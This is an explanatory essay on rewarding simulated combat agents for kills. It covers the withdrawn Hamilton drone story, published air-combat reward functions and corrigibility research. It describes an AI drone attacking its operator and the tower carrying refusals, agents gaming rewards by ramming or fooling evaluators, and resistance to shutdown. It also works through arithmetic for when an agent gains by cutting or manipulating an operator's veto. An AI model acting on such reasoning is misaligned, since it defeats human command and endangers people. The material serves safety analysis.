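# Counting Kills as Reward in Military AI: Incentives, Human Command and the Ethics of Optimising for Lethality

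## What it means to reward an agent for kills

A kill reward is a number that a training program gives a simulated combat agent when the agent destroys an enemy unit. Engineers use kill rewards because training needs a measure of success and destroyed targets are easy to count. The practice raises a safety question, whether an agent trained this way will stay under its commander's control, and a moral question, whether anyone should optimise a machine to kill. Both reached a wide public in June 2023 through a US Air Force colonel's story about a hypothetical drone that attacked its own operator. The colonel soon said that he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment, not a simulation.

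### Colonel Hamilton's drone

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at the Royal Aeronautical Society's summit on future air and space combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. He had helped develop a system that takes over an F-16 fighter to stop it from hitting the ground, and he was working on flight tests of F-16s that can dogfight autonomously. He warned against relying too much on AI, which he described as easy to trick.

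Robinson and Bridgewater recount his example in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. A drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each strike. Sometimes the drone identified a real site and the operator refused the strike, "but it got its points by killing that threat", so the drone killed the operator. After the trainers took points away for killing the operator, the drone targeted the communications tower that carried the operator's refusals.

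The society added a correction to its website on 2 June. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), Hamilton called the simulation a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military and said that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also denied that any such simulation had taken place, and said that Hamilton's comments had probably been taken out of context and that he had meant them as an anecdote. Hamilton's explanation fits the record better than hers, because his published words include "We were training it in simulation", and it is hard to think of a context that would make that sentence hypothetical.

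A little doubt remained at the time. The War Zone, in *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"*, pointed out that press officers at headquarters might know little about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton commanded a group. Full Fact could not check every simulation that the Air Force or its partners may have run. But Hamilton was the only source for the event and he withdrew his account, so there is no good reason to cite the story as something that happened. It is still unclear who devised the thought experiment.

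Hamilton did not withdraw the warning. He said that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, and experts disagreed about that. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023), Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubted that events could have unfolded as Hamilton described. He said that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this". Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that agents trained on rewards do surprising things quite often because they take their directions literally or exploit loopholes in the reward, and rarely because they reach some higher understanding and turn on their controllers. He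 gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and began pausing the game before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

Scharre's account is the more useful of the two for judging the thought experiment because it deals with how the training works. Hamilton described the drone as having "started realising" things, and a reader who takes that verb literally will imagine resentment or ambition, neither of which the training method requires.

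### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward, such as the points in Hamilton's story. The agent's environment is whatever it acts on, which for a combat agent in training is usually a simulator that models terrain, vehicles and weapons.

Training runs in a loop. The agent observes the current state, such as its own position and fuel and the bearing of a radar signal, and picks an action. The simulator then computes the new state and returns it with a single number, the reward. People write the reward function, the rule that produces this number. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, states that a reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". The reward is the training algorithm's only information about what the designers want.

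Training produces a policy, the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. In a simple problem the policy can be a table with one row for each state. In a combat simulator it is normally a neural network, and training changes the network's numerical settings so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Unlike a supervised learning model, which learns from examples that include the correct answer, a reinforcement learning agent has to discover good actions by trying them, along with many bad ones. This is a strong reason to train it in a simulator.

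Training does not aim at the next reward alone. In the standard formulation, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses, the goal is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. If a run lasts T steps and the rewards are r₁, r₂ and so on, the sum, which specialists call the return, is:

G = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … + r_T

"Expected" means the average over many runs, since chance affects each one. Designers often also apply a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

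G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The effect of a kill reward on an agent depends on the other terms in the sum and on how heavily later rewards are discounted. Suppose that a simulated aircraft loses 0.1 for fuel on each of the five steps it needs to reach a missile site, and gains 1 on the sixth step by destroying it. If it stays at base, it gets 0. Without discounting, the attack is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so training will favour attacking. With γ = 0.9 the attack is worth about 0.18, and training still favours it. With γ = 0.5 the attack is worth about −0.16, so the agent will learn to stay at base, even though the reward for the kill is still 1.

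A penalty is only another number in the sum of rewards. If an agent loses 5 points for a forbidden act that lets it earn 10, it still gains 5 points overall. A constraint is a limit that the policy must respect however much reward it could earn by breaking it. The War Zone touched on this difference when it asked why Hamilton's drone would merely "lose points" for attacking its own side. Designers could have tried to block the option outright, for instance with geofencing, a software boundary on where a system may operate.

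Training also doesn't account for anything the designers wanted but left out of the score. A chess program that earns reward for each captured piece may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The usual advice is therefore to reward winning instead and let the program learn when captures help. Destroyed missile sites are similar to captured pieces. They often contribute to the commander's goal, perhaps safe passage for other aircraft, and are far easier to count. When used as a reward, the number of destroyed sites is a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of what they want.

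Rewards normally stop when training ends, because engineers usually fix the policy before anyone uses it. A drone with a fixed policy would receive no points for firing in the field, but it would still choose the kinds of action that had earned points in the simulator.

### Four kinds of kill score

Military organisations and the press use "points" and "scores" for several arrangements that have little in common except a number and a target, and differ in what the number affects.

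A training reward changes the agent's policy. Hamilton's story is about this kind of kill score, the only kind that can give an artificial agent an incentive in the sense used earlier. In most combat simulations, the enemy units are vehicles or aircraft and the simulator contains no people, so "kill" is a technical term. It takes on its ordinary meaning only if someone puts the policy into a real weapon.

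An evaluation metric changes what people think of a finished system. Engineers might let a trained agent fight a thousand simulated engagements and record how many it wins, or how many opponents it destroys for each loss of its own. The agent learns nothing from the result. Weapons makers get a similar evaluation from real combat in Ukraine, where units buy equipment through a state marketplace, Brave1 Market. NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* reports the view of Oleg Rogynskyy, founder of the defence company Uforce, that the marketplace gives firms direct feedback on how well their products work in combat. But if developers train fifty versions of an agent and keep the one with the best kill ratio, the metric shapes the policy through selection, so evaluation metrics and training rewards are not fully separate.

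A targeting score is assigned to a person or object and affects whether they come up for attack during a mission. A system can produce one without reinforcement learning. The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that Fortune (2024) described using reporting from unnamed Israeli intelligence sources. In their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives from photographs, phone data and social connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 according to how many of those characteristics they matched. The data also included some civil defence workers, which is a reason to doubt what a high score meant. The score measured resemblance to known operatives rather than deaths, and the sources did not describe a system that learned to increase deaths.

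Rankings of this kind can still serve an effort to strike as many targets as possible. In the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began in February 2026, the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, attributes part of that pace to the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and command software. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* adds that Anthropic's language model Claude ranked targets inside Maven by strategic importance. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that such systems mainly serve to generate "as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible". He said the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. In that case the pressure to produce more targets comes from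 the people who run the system, and the software itself might contain no reward for kills.

Giving points to human soldiers changes what they have reason to do. The largest current example is Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, which awards points called ePoints. A unit uploads video of a strike, officials verify it, and the unit spends its points on drones, ground robots or electronic warfare equipment. In *Updated e-Points system*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence quotes the minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying "the more targets they destroy, the more points they earn". A unit can also earn points by sending an unmanned vehicle on a supply run in place of soldiers, according to Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement*.

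The ministry adjusts the values much as an engineer tunes a reward function. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that in September 2025 the ministry doubled the points for hitting Russian personnel, because Russia had turned to small infantry assault groups. On 4 December 2026 it announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times the usual points for downing a jet-powered attack drone. Fedorov has described ePoints as a foundation for "troop motivation and the mathematics of war" (*Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits*, The Kyiv Independent, 2026).

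Awarding soldiers points for kills only partly resembles reinforcement learning, because soldiers know what the points are for and can put them aside. One participant in the programme says in *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* that units compete for rank until the Russians launch an offensive. Then "the competition stops", and everyone works on whatever best protects Ukrainian lives, regardless of the points. He is describing his own side and may flatter it, but a trained policy could not set its reward aside in this way unless its designers had found a way to put the larger purpose into training.

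### The positions in dispute

The main argument about artificial agents is over the training reward, and it concerns both safety and morality. On safety, some hold that a reward for kills gives a capable agent a reason to bypass anyone who can refuse it a strike. Others hold that engineers can specify a lethal objective safely if human authority always takes precedence over the score and they test the agent thoroughly before use. On morality, some hold that optimising a weapon for lethality can be right when the cause is just, the targets are lawful and a more effective weapon would save lives. Others hold that optimising a machine to kill is wrong even if it does exactly what its commander intends.

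## How combat agents are scored in training and in the field

Several research groups have published the reward functions they used to train simulated fighter aircraft. Most of these functions give a large reward for a kill or a victory, a large penalty for being shot down, and much smaller rewards at every step for good position and safe flight. The sizes of these rewards and penalties determine which losses an agent will accept in exchange for a kill, and they differ considerably between groups. Much less has been published about systems closer to real use.

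### What a kill is worth

*Light Aircraft Game* (Cao, 2025) describes the rewards in a simulator of the same name, which trains aircraft agents in one-on-one and two-on-two combat. An agent gains 200 points for shooting down an opponent and loses 200 if a missile brings it down or if it crashes. The other terms are small. Two altitude penalties, each between 0 and −1, discourage flying too low, or too slowly near the ground. A posture reward rises when the agent points its nose at an enemy within effective range and falls when an enemy points at the agent.

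Ignoring smaller terms, an agent in a two-against-two fight earns 200 if it shoots down one enemy and survives. If it shoots down both enemies and a missile already in flight then destroys it, it earns 200 + 200 − 200, which is also 200. If training maximises the plain sum, the agent has no reason to prefer either outcome.

Discounting favours taking the second kill because the penalty always arrives later. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a missile that hits 50 steps after the second kill, the penalty of 200 is worth only about 121 at the moment of the kill. The agent therefore gains about 79 by taking the shot and losing the aircraft.

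This is not obviously a bad trade. A commander might gladly exchange one cheap drone for two enemy fighters, but would think very differently about losing a piloted aircraft. But the reward values set a one-for-one exchange rate whether or not anyone wanted it, and Cao, who was comparing training algorithms, does not discuss the rate.

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that an agent will accept penalties in exchange for kills. The team, from a Swiss AI institute and the Swiss defence procurement agency, trained one policy to fight, another to escape, and a third, the "commander", to choose between them for each aircraft. The fight policy receives a "killing reward" of between 1 and 2 for each kill. It loses 2 for being shot down, 2 for shooting down a friendly aircraft, and 5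 for leaving the permitted area. The team wanted the total to be negative for an agent that destroys two opponents and then leaves the area, and it is, because two kills earn at most 4.

These values also give the agent more reason to protect its own aircraft than those in the Light Aircraft Game do. If each kill earns k, getting two kills and then being shot down earns 2k − 2, while getting one kill and surviving earns k. Since k is never more than 2, the agent can't increase its plain sum of rewards by giving up its aircraft for the second kill.

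Discounting weakens the guarantee here too. Selmonaj and colleagues trained with a factor of 0.95. If the agent earns the full 4 for two kills and leaves the area five steps later, typically half a second in their simulator, the exit penalty is discounted to about 3.9 and the total is positive again. An agent chasing an enemy towards the boundary could therefore learn that the kill is worth the exit, although the designers had set the numbers to prevent that.

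The reward for a kill has two parts. One is larger when the agent attacks from behind the enemy, which is the safest place to shoot from. The other depends on ammunition, and the team meant it to encourage efficiency. But the printed formula divides the ammunition used by the starting ammunition, so the reward grows as the agent fires more. This may be a misprint. If the training code matched the formula, an agent that wasted shots before a kill received a larger reward than one that did not.

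Another option is to reward the result of the fight and not the kills. Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, give 1,000 for a victory and −1,000 for a defeat in long-range fights of two against two. These are multiplied by 0.3, so they add 300 or −300 to the total reward. A side wins by destroying both opponents or by having more aircraft left after 15 minutes. A kill has value only as a step towards winning, in line with the usual advice to reward chess programs for winning and not for taking pieces. The agent also earns up to 0.4 per step for position and loses up to 0.3 per step when an enemy missile approaches. It would earn as much from 750 steps in a perfect position as from a victory.

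A few months later, the same three researchers and four others returned to rewarding kills in *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The team's reward has separate terms for a win, a loss, each enemy destroyed and each of its own aircraft destroyed. The paper gives these terms as symbols without values, so readers cannot work out what the team would give up for a kill.

### Whether a lost teammate costs anything

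The drone in Hamilton's scenario attacked its own side. The closest equivalent in published reward functions is the penalty for losing a friendly aircraft. Designers handle this penalty in very different ways, and several leave it out.

Cao lists no reward term for losing a wingman. If the enemy shoots down one aircraft of a pair, only that aircraft receives the −200 penalty. Both algorithms Cao tested train the pair towards a cooperative objective, so some of the penalty may still affect the survivor's training, but the listed rewards don't ensure this.

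Selmonaj and colleagues deduct 2 from an agent's reward when it shoots down a friendly aircraft, but nothing when the enemy shoots one down. In the first of two alternatives they tried, each agent also received half of its teammates' rewards, so a teammate's loss would have reduced its reward by 1. This version performed worst of the three. One type of aircraft did better and the other worse, and the researchers suspected that some agents had become "lazy", collecting reward for their partners' work.

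In the second alternative, a friendly-fire incident also reduced the victim's reward by 2. Friendly fire became less common, but more fights ended in a draw because the agents flew more cautiously. The team kept the original reward, reasoning that accepting some risk of friendly fire improved combat performance. That choice is reasonable for an experiment that counts wins, but it would be strange for an air force. It resulted from the evaluation metric, which did not count how many of its own aircraft a side shot down while winning. For the commander policy, the team dropped the friendly-fire penalty entirely.

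| Reward function | Enemy destroyed | Own aircraft shot down | Teammate shot down by the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao | +200 | −200 | No listed term |
| Selmonaj and colleagues, fight policy | +1 to +2 | −2 | No cost |
| Li, Liu and Gao | Counts only through victory | Counts only through defeat | Counts only through defeat |
| Liu and colleagues | Shared sum, value not given | Shared penalty, value not given | The same shared penalty |

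With a reward for victory alone, a team that wins with one aircraft left gets the same reward as a team that wins with two, apart from the small terms. The shared penalty in *DRG-MAPPO* is the only one of the four that always lowers the survivor's reward when a teammate is lost. Even so, the aircraft learned to use each other as bait, with one flying straight ahead to draw enemy fire while the other turned to attack from the side. Liu and colleagues present this as a success, and human pilots use decoys as well. A penalty for losses does not prevent the tactic as long as the extra kills and wins add more reward than the extra losses take away.

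None of these simulators includes a human operator who can refuse a strike. The "commander" in the Swiss work is another trained policy that switches the aircraft's fight and escape policies on and off. Because the agent never encounters a veto in training, the published rewards neither penalise nor encourage defying one.

### Why kills alone teach slowly

Specialists call a kill reward sparse because an untrained agent almost never earns it. The agent moves its controls more or less at random, and to get a kill it would have to close on an enemy, keep its nose pointed at the target for long enough, and fire at the right moment. Until it does, every policy it tries earns the same reward, so the training algorithm has no basis for favouring a near miss over flying in circles.

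Missiles make this worse by adding a delay between the launch and the hit. *UAV Formation Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Decision Based on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* attributes the difficulty of learning when to launch at long range to this delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 200 that arrives 200 steps after the launch counts for only about 27 when the agent decides to fire. The algorithm must also work out which of the actions in between deserve credit. That team let expert rules control the launch. Cao reports that learning to fire from scratch is also difficult in the Light Aircraft Game, so training there has to start from prior knowledge about firing.

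In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024) measured how hard it is to learn the whole sequence of catching an opponent, holding a lock for five seconds and firing. Their simulated aircraft carried one missile, and a hit earned a reward of 800. TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to hit an opponent that flew in a straight line. SAC, another standard algorithm, hit it 99 per cent of the time without any demonstrations. The team's own method, which also trained the agent to copy a scripted pilot's actions from 20 successful fights, hit it every time. Against an opponent that flew in circles, SAC's hit rate fell to 76 per cent, while the team's method still reached 96.5 per cent.

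Reward shaping is the most common answer to sparse rewards. Designers add small intermediate payments that tell the agent whether it is getting closer to a kill. Li, Liu and Gao pay this amount at each step, before weighting:

(1 − θ/π) × e^(−d/D)

θ is the angle between the aircraft's direction of flight and the line to the nearest enemy, d is the distance to that enemy, and D is a constant that sets the distance scale. At distance D, an aircraft earns about 0.37 for pointing straight at the enemy, half of that for being side-on, and nothing for pointing directly away. The agent now learns something from every step, even in fights where nobody fires.

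An agent can learn to dogfight without any reward for kills. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat*, Tasbas, Sahin and Ure (2023) rewarded position alone. An agent behind the enemy at close range earns up to 1 point per step, with the full point if its nose is aimed exactly at the enemy and half a point if it is 15 degrees off. When the enemy is behind the agent, the same scale runs down to −1, and a collision also subtracts 1. The simulation has one aircraft on each side and no weapons.

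This reward suits a study of manoeuvring, but in an armed aircraft it would give the agent an incentive to keep a beaten opponent in front of it indefinitely. The agent collects more reward the longer it follows the enemy, and a shot that ended the fight would also end the reward.

### When the small terms outweigh the kill

Shaping terms are also proxies, and because the agent collects them at every step, they can add up to more than the reward for the outcome the designers wanted. In Cao's missile fights, the best average score was about 1,090. Shooting down two enemies earns only 400, so most of that score probably came from the posture term, and the number of kills can't be determined from the score alone.

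The problem is clearer in Li, Zuo and colleagues' results. Their agent gains 800 for a hit, but loses a little at each step for its distance from the enemy and the angle of its nose, 4 for flying outside a set band of altitudes, and 6 for launching. Against the circling opponent, the team's method hit in 96.5 per cent of fights, while another algorithm, DSAC-v2, never hit. Yet the two methods' average total rewards, which training was meant to raise, were almost the same, at about −1,187 and −1,198.

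Some of the Harbin agents shot the opponent down with the missile, but others learned to ram it, which the team had not asked for. The team deliberately gave ramming none of the 800 points, and does not explain why the agents did it anyway. A likely reason is that the agent loses points at every step until the fight ends, so a collision stops the losses. If so, this is a small case of specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. The reward also included no penalty for destroying the agent's own simulated aircraft.

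Selmonaj and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained the escape policy. Their basic version penalised the aircraft for being shot down by an enemy, hitting a friendly aircraft or leaving the permitted area. It could fire at pursuers but got no reward for killing them. The team then tried adding 0.1 for every step spent more than 13 kilometres from the opponents and subtracting 0.1 for every step closer than 6. Twenty steps at the safe distance earned 2, enough to cancel the penalty for being shot down, and a fight could last 300 steps. With this change, the aircraft survived for slightly less time. A version that also rewarded speed led to more defeats, partly because fast aircraft flew out of the permitted area. After these results, the team went back to using only penalties.

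Adding shaping terms speeds up learning but gives the agent more ways to earn points without completing its task. Engineers have several remedies, such as hard limits on behaviour and tests designed to expose loopholes. The argument that a lethal objective can be specified safely depends on these remedies.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known contest between combat agents is the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the trials as a low-risk first stage of its Air Combat Evolution programme, which aimed to build trust in autonomous air combat. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the event and the agent that the defence company Lockheed Martin entered.

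Eight teams entered agents that flew a simulated F-16 in one-against-one dogfights. An aircraft damaged its opponent, without firing simulated bullets, whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the attacker's nose. Damage accumulated faster at short range, at 1 per second at 500 feet and 0.2 per second at 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no loser after five minutes was a draw.

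The contest lasted three days. On the first day, the teams' agents fought opponents written by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which had built the simulator. On the second day they fought each other, and on the third the four best teams played a knockout tournament. An agent from Heron Systems, a small company, won, and Lockheed Martin's came second. Heron's agent also beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course by five fights to none.

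Lockheed Martin's design had three fighting policies and a selector policy that chose among them ten times a second. The first fighting policy earned reward for getting behind the opponent and staying there. The other two were "shooters", one aggressive and one conservative. They earned reward for pointing at the opponent and for being in a position to hit it, and lost reward when the opponent was in a position to hit them. All three lost reward for flying too low.

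The shooters' reward did not depend on where the agent was relative to the opponent's tail, so they learned to attack from every direction, including head-on. Against the human pilot, the agent took aggressive shots from the front and the side. Peacetime training rules forbid fighter pilots to make head-on gun attacks, because aircraft closing at such speed can easily collide. The agent therefore relied partly on a tactic that its opponent's training ruled out. Only the first policy lost points for coming too close, and only when it approached from behind, so the agent's reward did not penalise the risk of a head-on collision.

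The simulator also gave each agent the exact position, speed and health of its opponent, with no sensor error. The five wins are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an excellent dogfighter in a simulator with those rules, but weaker evidence about how such an agent would perform in a fight between real aircraft.

The trials also provide a rare measurement of what shaping adds. While developing the selector, the Lockheed Martin team trained one version only on the gun terms, which rewarded it for being in a position to hit the opponent and penalised it for the reverse. In 300 fights against three test opponents, this version won 91 more than it lost. The version the team entered also had small terms for pointing at the enemy and staying above the minimum altitude, and its margin was 134. The two versions differed in other ways, including how long their component policies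 had trained. Two later versions allow a closer comparison because they used the same component policies as the gun-only one and added the small terms back. Their margins were 119 and 126, although the mix of starting positions still differed. The component policies had themselves trained with shaping, so removing it entirely would probably have reduced the margin further.

Even running the same networks on a different type of graphics processor changed their outputs by about a millionth. The agent acted 50 times a second, and over a fight these differences grew large enough to turn some wins into losses. The team solved this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training. Pope and colleagues report that the wider DARPA programme culminated in live flights with full-scale aircraft. Lockheed Martin planned to add incomplete information to its simulator, to model other aircraft from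 small drones to the F-22, and to move towards full-scale deployment.

### What is public about newer systems

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a method for controlling a swarm of drones that searches for targets and strikes them. The method, heterogeneous graph spatio-temporal reasoning (HG-STR), deals with jamming, which splits the swarm into groups that cannot communicate with each other. Their paper, *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation*, appeared in May 2026 in the Chinese journal *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*.

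Each drone keeps its own map of the battle as a network of linked points that represent drones, targets and areas still to search. One component stores earlier observations for when the drone loses sight of something, and another picks out the relevant messages from other drones. A trained network then assigns each drone a target and sets how much of its resources to use. In simulation, the swarm's task completion rate was 37.14 per cent higher than that of rule-based methods. The swarm still succeeded in 94 per cent of tasks when drones could communicate only over very short distances.

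The press coverage was more dramatic. IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* reports that ten drones found and destroyed every target in an area of 100 by 100 kilometres, taking 6.6 milliseconds per decision, and that the researchers see the potential for a "100 per cent kill rate". The two success rates both come from simulation, probably under different conditions, so they need not conflict.

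The journal's abstract reports task completion, an evaluation metric, but does not give the training reward, which could have been based on destroyed targets, time saved, distance flown or some mixture. The order to seek and kill all enemy targets, quoted by IBTimes UK, describes a mission and does not specify the reward either. The abstract describes what the drones' map contains, but mentions neither civilians nor a human operator. According to IBTimes UK, the researchers think the technology could eventually support fleets that enter areas completely cut off from human command. Drones in such an area could not receive an operator's refusal, whatever reward they were trained on.

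Even less is available about the training of two systems outside the research literature. The software in a Swedish drone test in January 2026 ranked its targets, and a system from the American company Scout AI takes its goal in words. No reward function for either appears to be public. The ranking and the goal don't show what the developers rewarded in training, or whether they used reinforcement learning at all.

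## The case that kill scoring sets an agent against its commander

Some AI researchers hold that a kill reward gives a capable agent a reason to get around anyone who can refuse it a strike, even if the agent is neither hostile nor faulty. Each kill adds to the agent's total reward, each refusal limits it, and training favours whatever increases it. If the agent loses less reward by preventing refusals than by accepting them, the process that taught it to hit targets can also teach it to prevent refusals.

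### The chess robot

The argument began at a 2008 conference, where the roboticist Ron Arkin ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro answered that even a chess robot could do harm, in a talk reproduced in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009).

Omohundro (2008) argued that a robot built to play good chess will resist attempts to turn it off unless its designers take special precautions, because it cannot play chess when it is off. The robot has an instrumental incentive to stay on, meaning that it is not rewarded for staying on but has a reason to do so because it helps the robot obtain its reward.

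Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, traces the problem to the way engineers state goals. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes a "standard model" of AI in which a system optimises a fixed, known objective. He thinks this model will fail in the real world because people cannot write down their objectives completely and correctly. He makes the same case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* and warns that people may lose control of capable machines altogether. A reward of 10 for each missile site is a fixed objective, and it omits everything that might lead a commander to spare a site, such as a school next door or a ceasefire that has just begun.

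In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named the property designers would want instead. An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, despite the "default incentives for rational agents to resist". On this view, designers can expect an agent to resist refusals unless they build it to obey them.

Colijn and Podar (2025) apply these ideas to weapons in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They criticise a draft text from a United Nations expert group, which they think relies too much on testing and human control. In one of their scenarios, commanders recall a unit after a confrontation has calmed down, but the system carries on because the recall contradicts its objective to "defend at all costs". They conclude that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons. This conclusion is stronger than their invented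 scenarios can support, and they do not work out when a system would gain by resisting its commanders.

### What a refusal costs

Suppose a simulated drone finds ten missile sites and scores 10 points for each one it destroys. If a human operator vetoes three of the strikes and the drone obeys, it scores 70 instead of 100. Any way of removing the veto that loses the drone fewer than 30 points would therefore leave it with a higher score than obeying. For example, if it could leave radio range by burning fuel worth 5 points, and could still fire without approval, it would score 95.

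In general, let v be the share of strikes that the operator refuses, n the number of targets, k the reward for each kill and c the cost of removing the veto. Removing the veto pays when:

c < v × n × k

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 10 × 10 = 30. It grows with the refusal rate, so the incentive is strongest under a careful operator and disappears under one who approves everything. It also grows with the kill reward, which designers often set far above the other terms.

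Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, treats human override in the same way, as a standing expected loss equal to the probability of an intervention times the loss expected if one comes. He argues that this loss applies to any goal that takes time to achieve and does not require people to be alive and well. Destroying missile sites is such a goal. But the agent may have no way to reduce the veto that leaves it better off, and Clark then calls the loss "a regret".

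Attempts to remove a veto can also fail, and Clark includes this in his calculation. The expected gain from an attempt, compared with obeying, is:

q × Δ − c − p × (d′ − d)

q is the chance that the attempt works, and Δ is how much reward it recovers if it does. p is the chance that it provokes an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, d′ is the loss from that intervention, and d is the ordinary cost of the veto. Suppose that the drone can try to cut the radio link for 5 points. Success recovers the full 30. If the commander notices, he ends the mission and the drone loses all 100. If every attempt either works or gets caught, the gain is 30q − 5 − 70(1 − q), or 100q − 75. The attempt pays only if it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time.

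An agent may also need the people it would cut off. If the operator's own sensors supply the locations of four of the ten sites, a drone that breaks the link can find only six and scores 60, less than the 70 it scores by obeying. Clark shows that when an agent gains more from people's help than it loses to their veto, removing them lowers its reward, even if removal carries no penalty and is certain to work. He adds that this protection weakens as agents become more capable and need people less.

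He also points out that employees, firms and contractors face the same calculation, and almost never remove the people above them. They make themselves hard to replace, or they control what their superiors know. A drone's equivalent would be to influence what the operator sees. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an experiment in which people watched video of a robotic hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The agent had no concept of deceiving anyone. Its reward came from the viewers' approval, and this was an easy way to get it.

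A simple design choice can make it useless for a drone to remove its operator, but the drone may still gain by influencing the operator's decisions. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* asked whether the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story was locked out of acting against its operator's decision. If a drone needs an explicit yes before each shot, silencing the operator cuts its score from 70 points to zero. It can still earn the other 30 points if it can make the three doubtful sites look like good targets.

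The effect of a refusal also depends on the operator's reason for it. If the three vetoed sites are decoys that earn nothing and waste missiles, obeying the refusals helps the drone, and training will favour it. Clark limits his argument to agents that give no value to correction, and *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) makes a similar argument about robots that assume their reward function is correct. A refusal lowers the agent's reward when the reward function leaves out the operator's reason. Refusals meant to protect civilians are likely to be of this kind, because most combat simulators contain no civilians.

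### Why penalties do not settle it

The obvious remedy, deducting points for attacking the operator, works only while the penalty exceeds the points the drone can expect to lose to the veto. With a penalty of 50 in the ten-target mission, the drone would gain 30 points by attacking and lose 50, so training favours obedience. Each further target adds 3 points to the expected loss from the veto. With 17 targets that loss is 51, and attacking the operator gives the higher score again. A penalty of 1,000 is enough only up to 333 targets.

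Discounting limits this growth. If a new target appears at every step, the veto reduces the agent's reward by 3 per step, and over an endless mission the discounted loss is 3 / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 300, so a penalty above 300 would work for a mission of any length. A penalty of 50 would be enough if γ were below 0.94. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a similar threshold for an agent deciding whether to confront the people who can shut it down, which benefits from confrontation only above a certain discount factor. Clark reports a related theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which more patient agents will give up more to control whether anyone presses their shutdown button.

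Current combat agents give much less weight to future targets than the example suggests, because their steps last a fraction of a second and their targets can be far apart. If 100 steps separate one target from the next and γ is 0.99, all future refusals together reduce the agent's discounted return by less than 5 points. An agent trained this way would have little to gain from removing an operator. Relying on this would be unwise, because training a drone to plan a long patrol requires giving distant rewards more weight.

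A penalty also has to grow with the reward it is meant to offset. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) models a "child" agent that earns reward for its own task and for serving the requests of a "mother" who supervises it. The researchers gave the child an action that switched the mother off. If the reward for serving her fell below about 0.82 of the reward for its own task, the child earned more by switching her off. When the reward for its own task was high, some versions of the agent frequently switched her off in all five training runs. A fixed reward for serving the mother did not protect her, and it would have had to rise with the reward for the child's own task.

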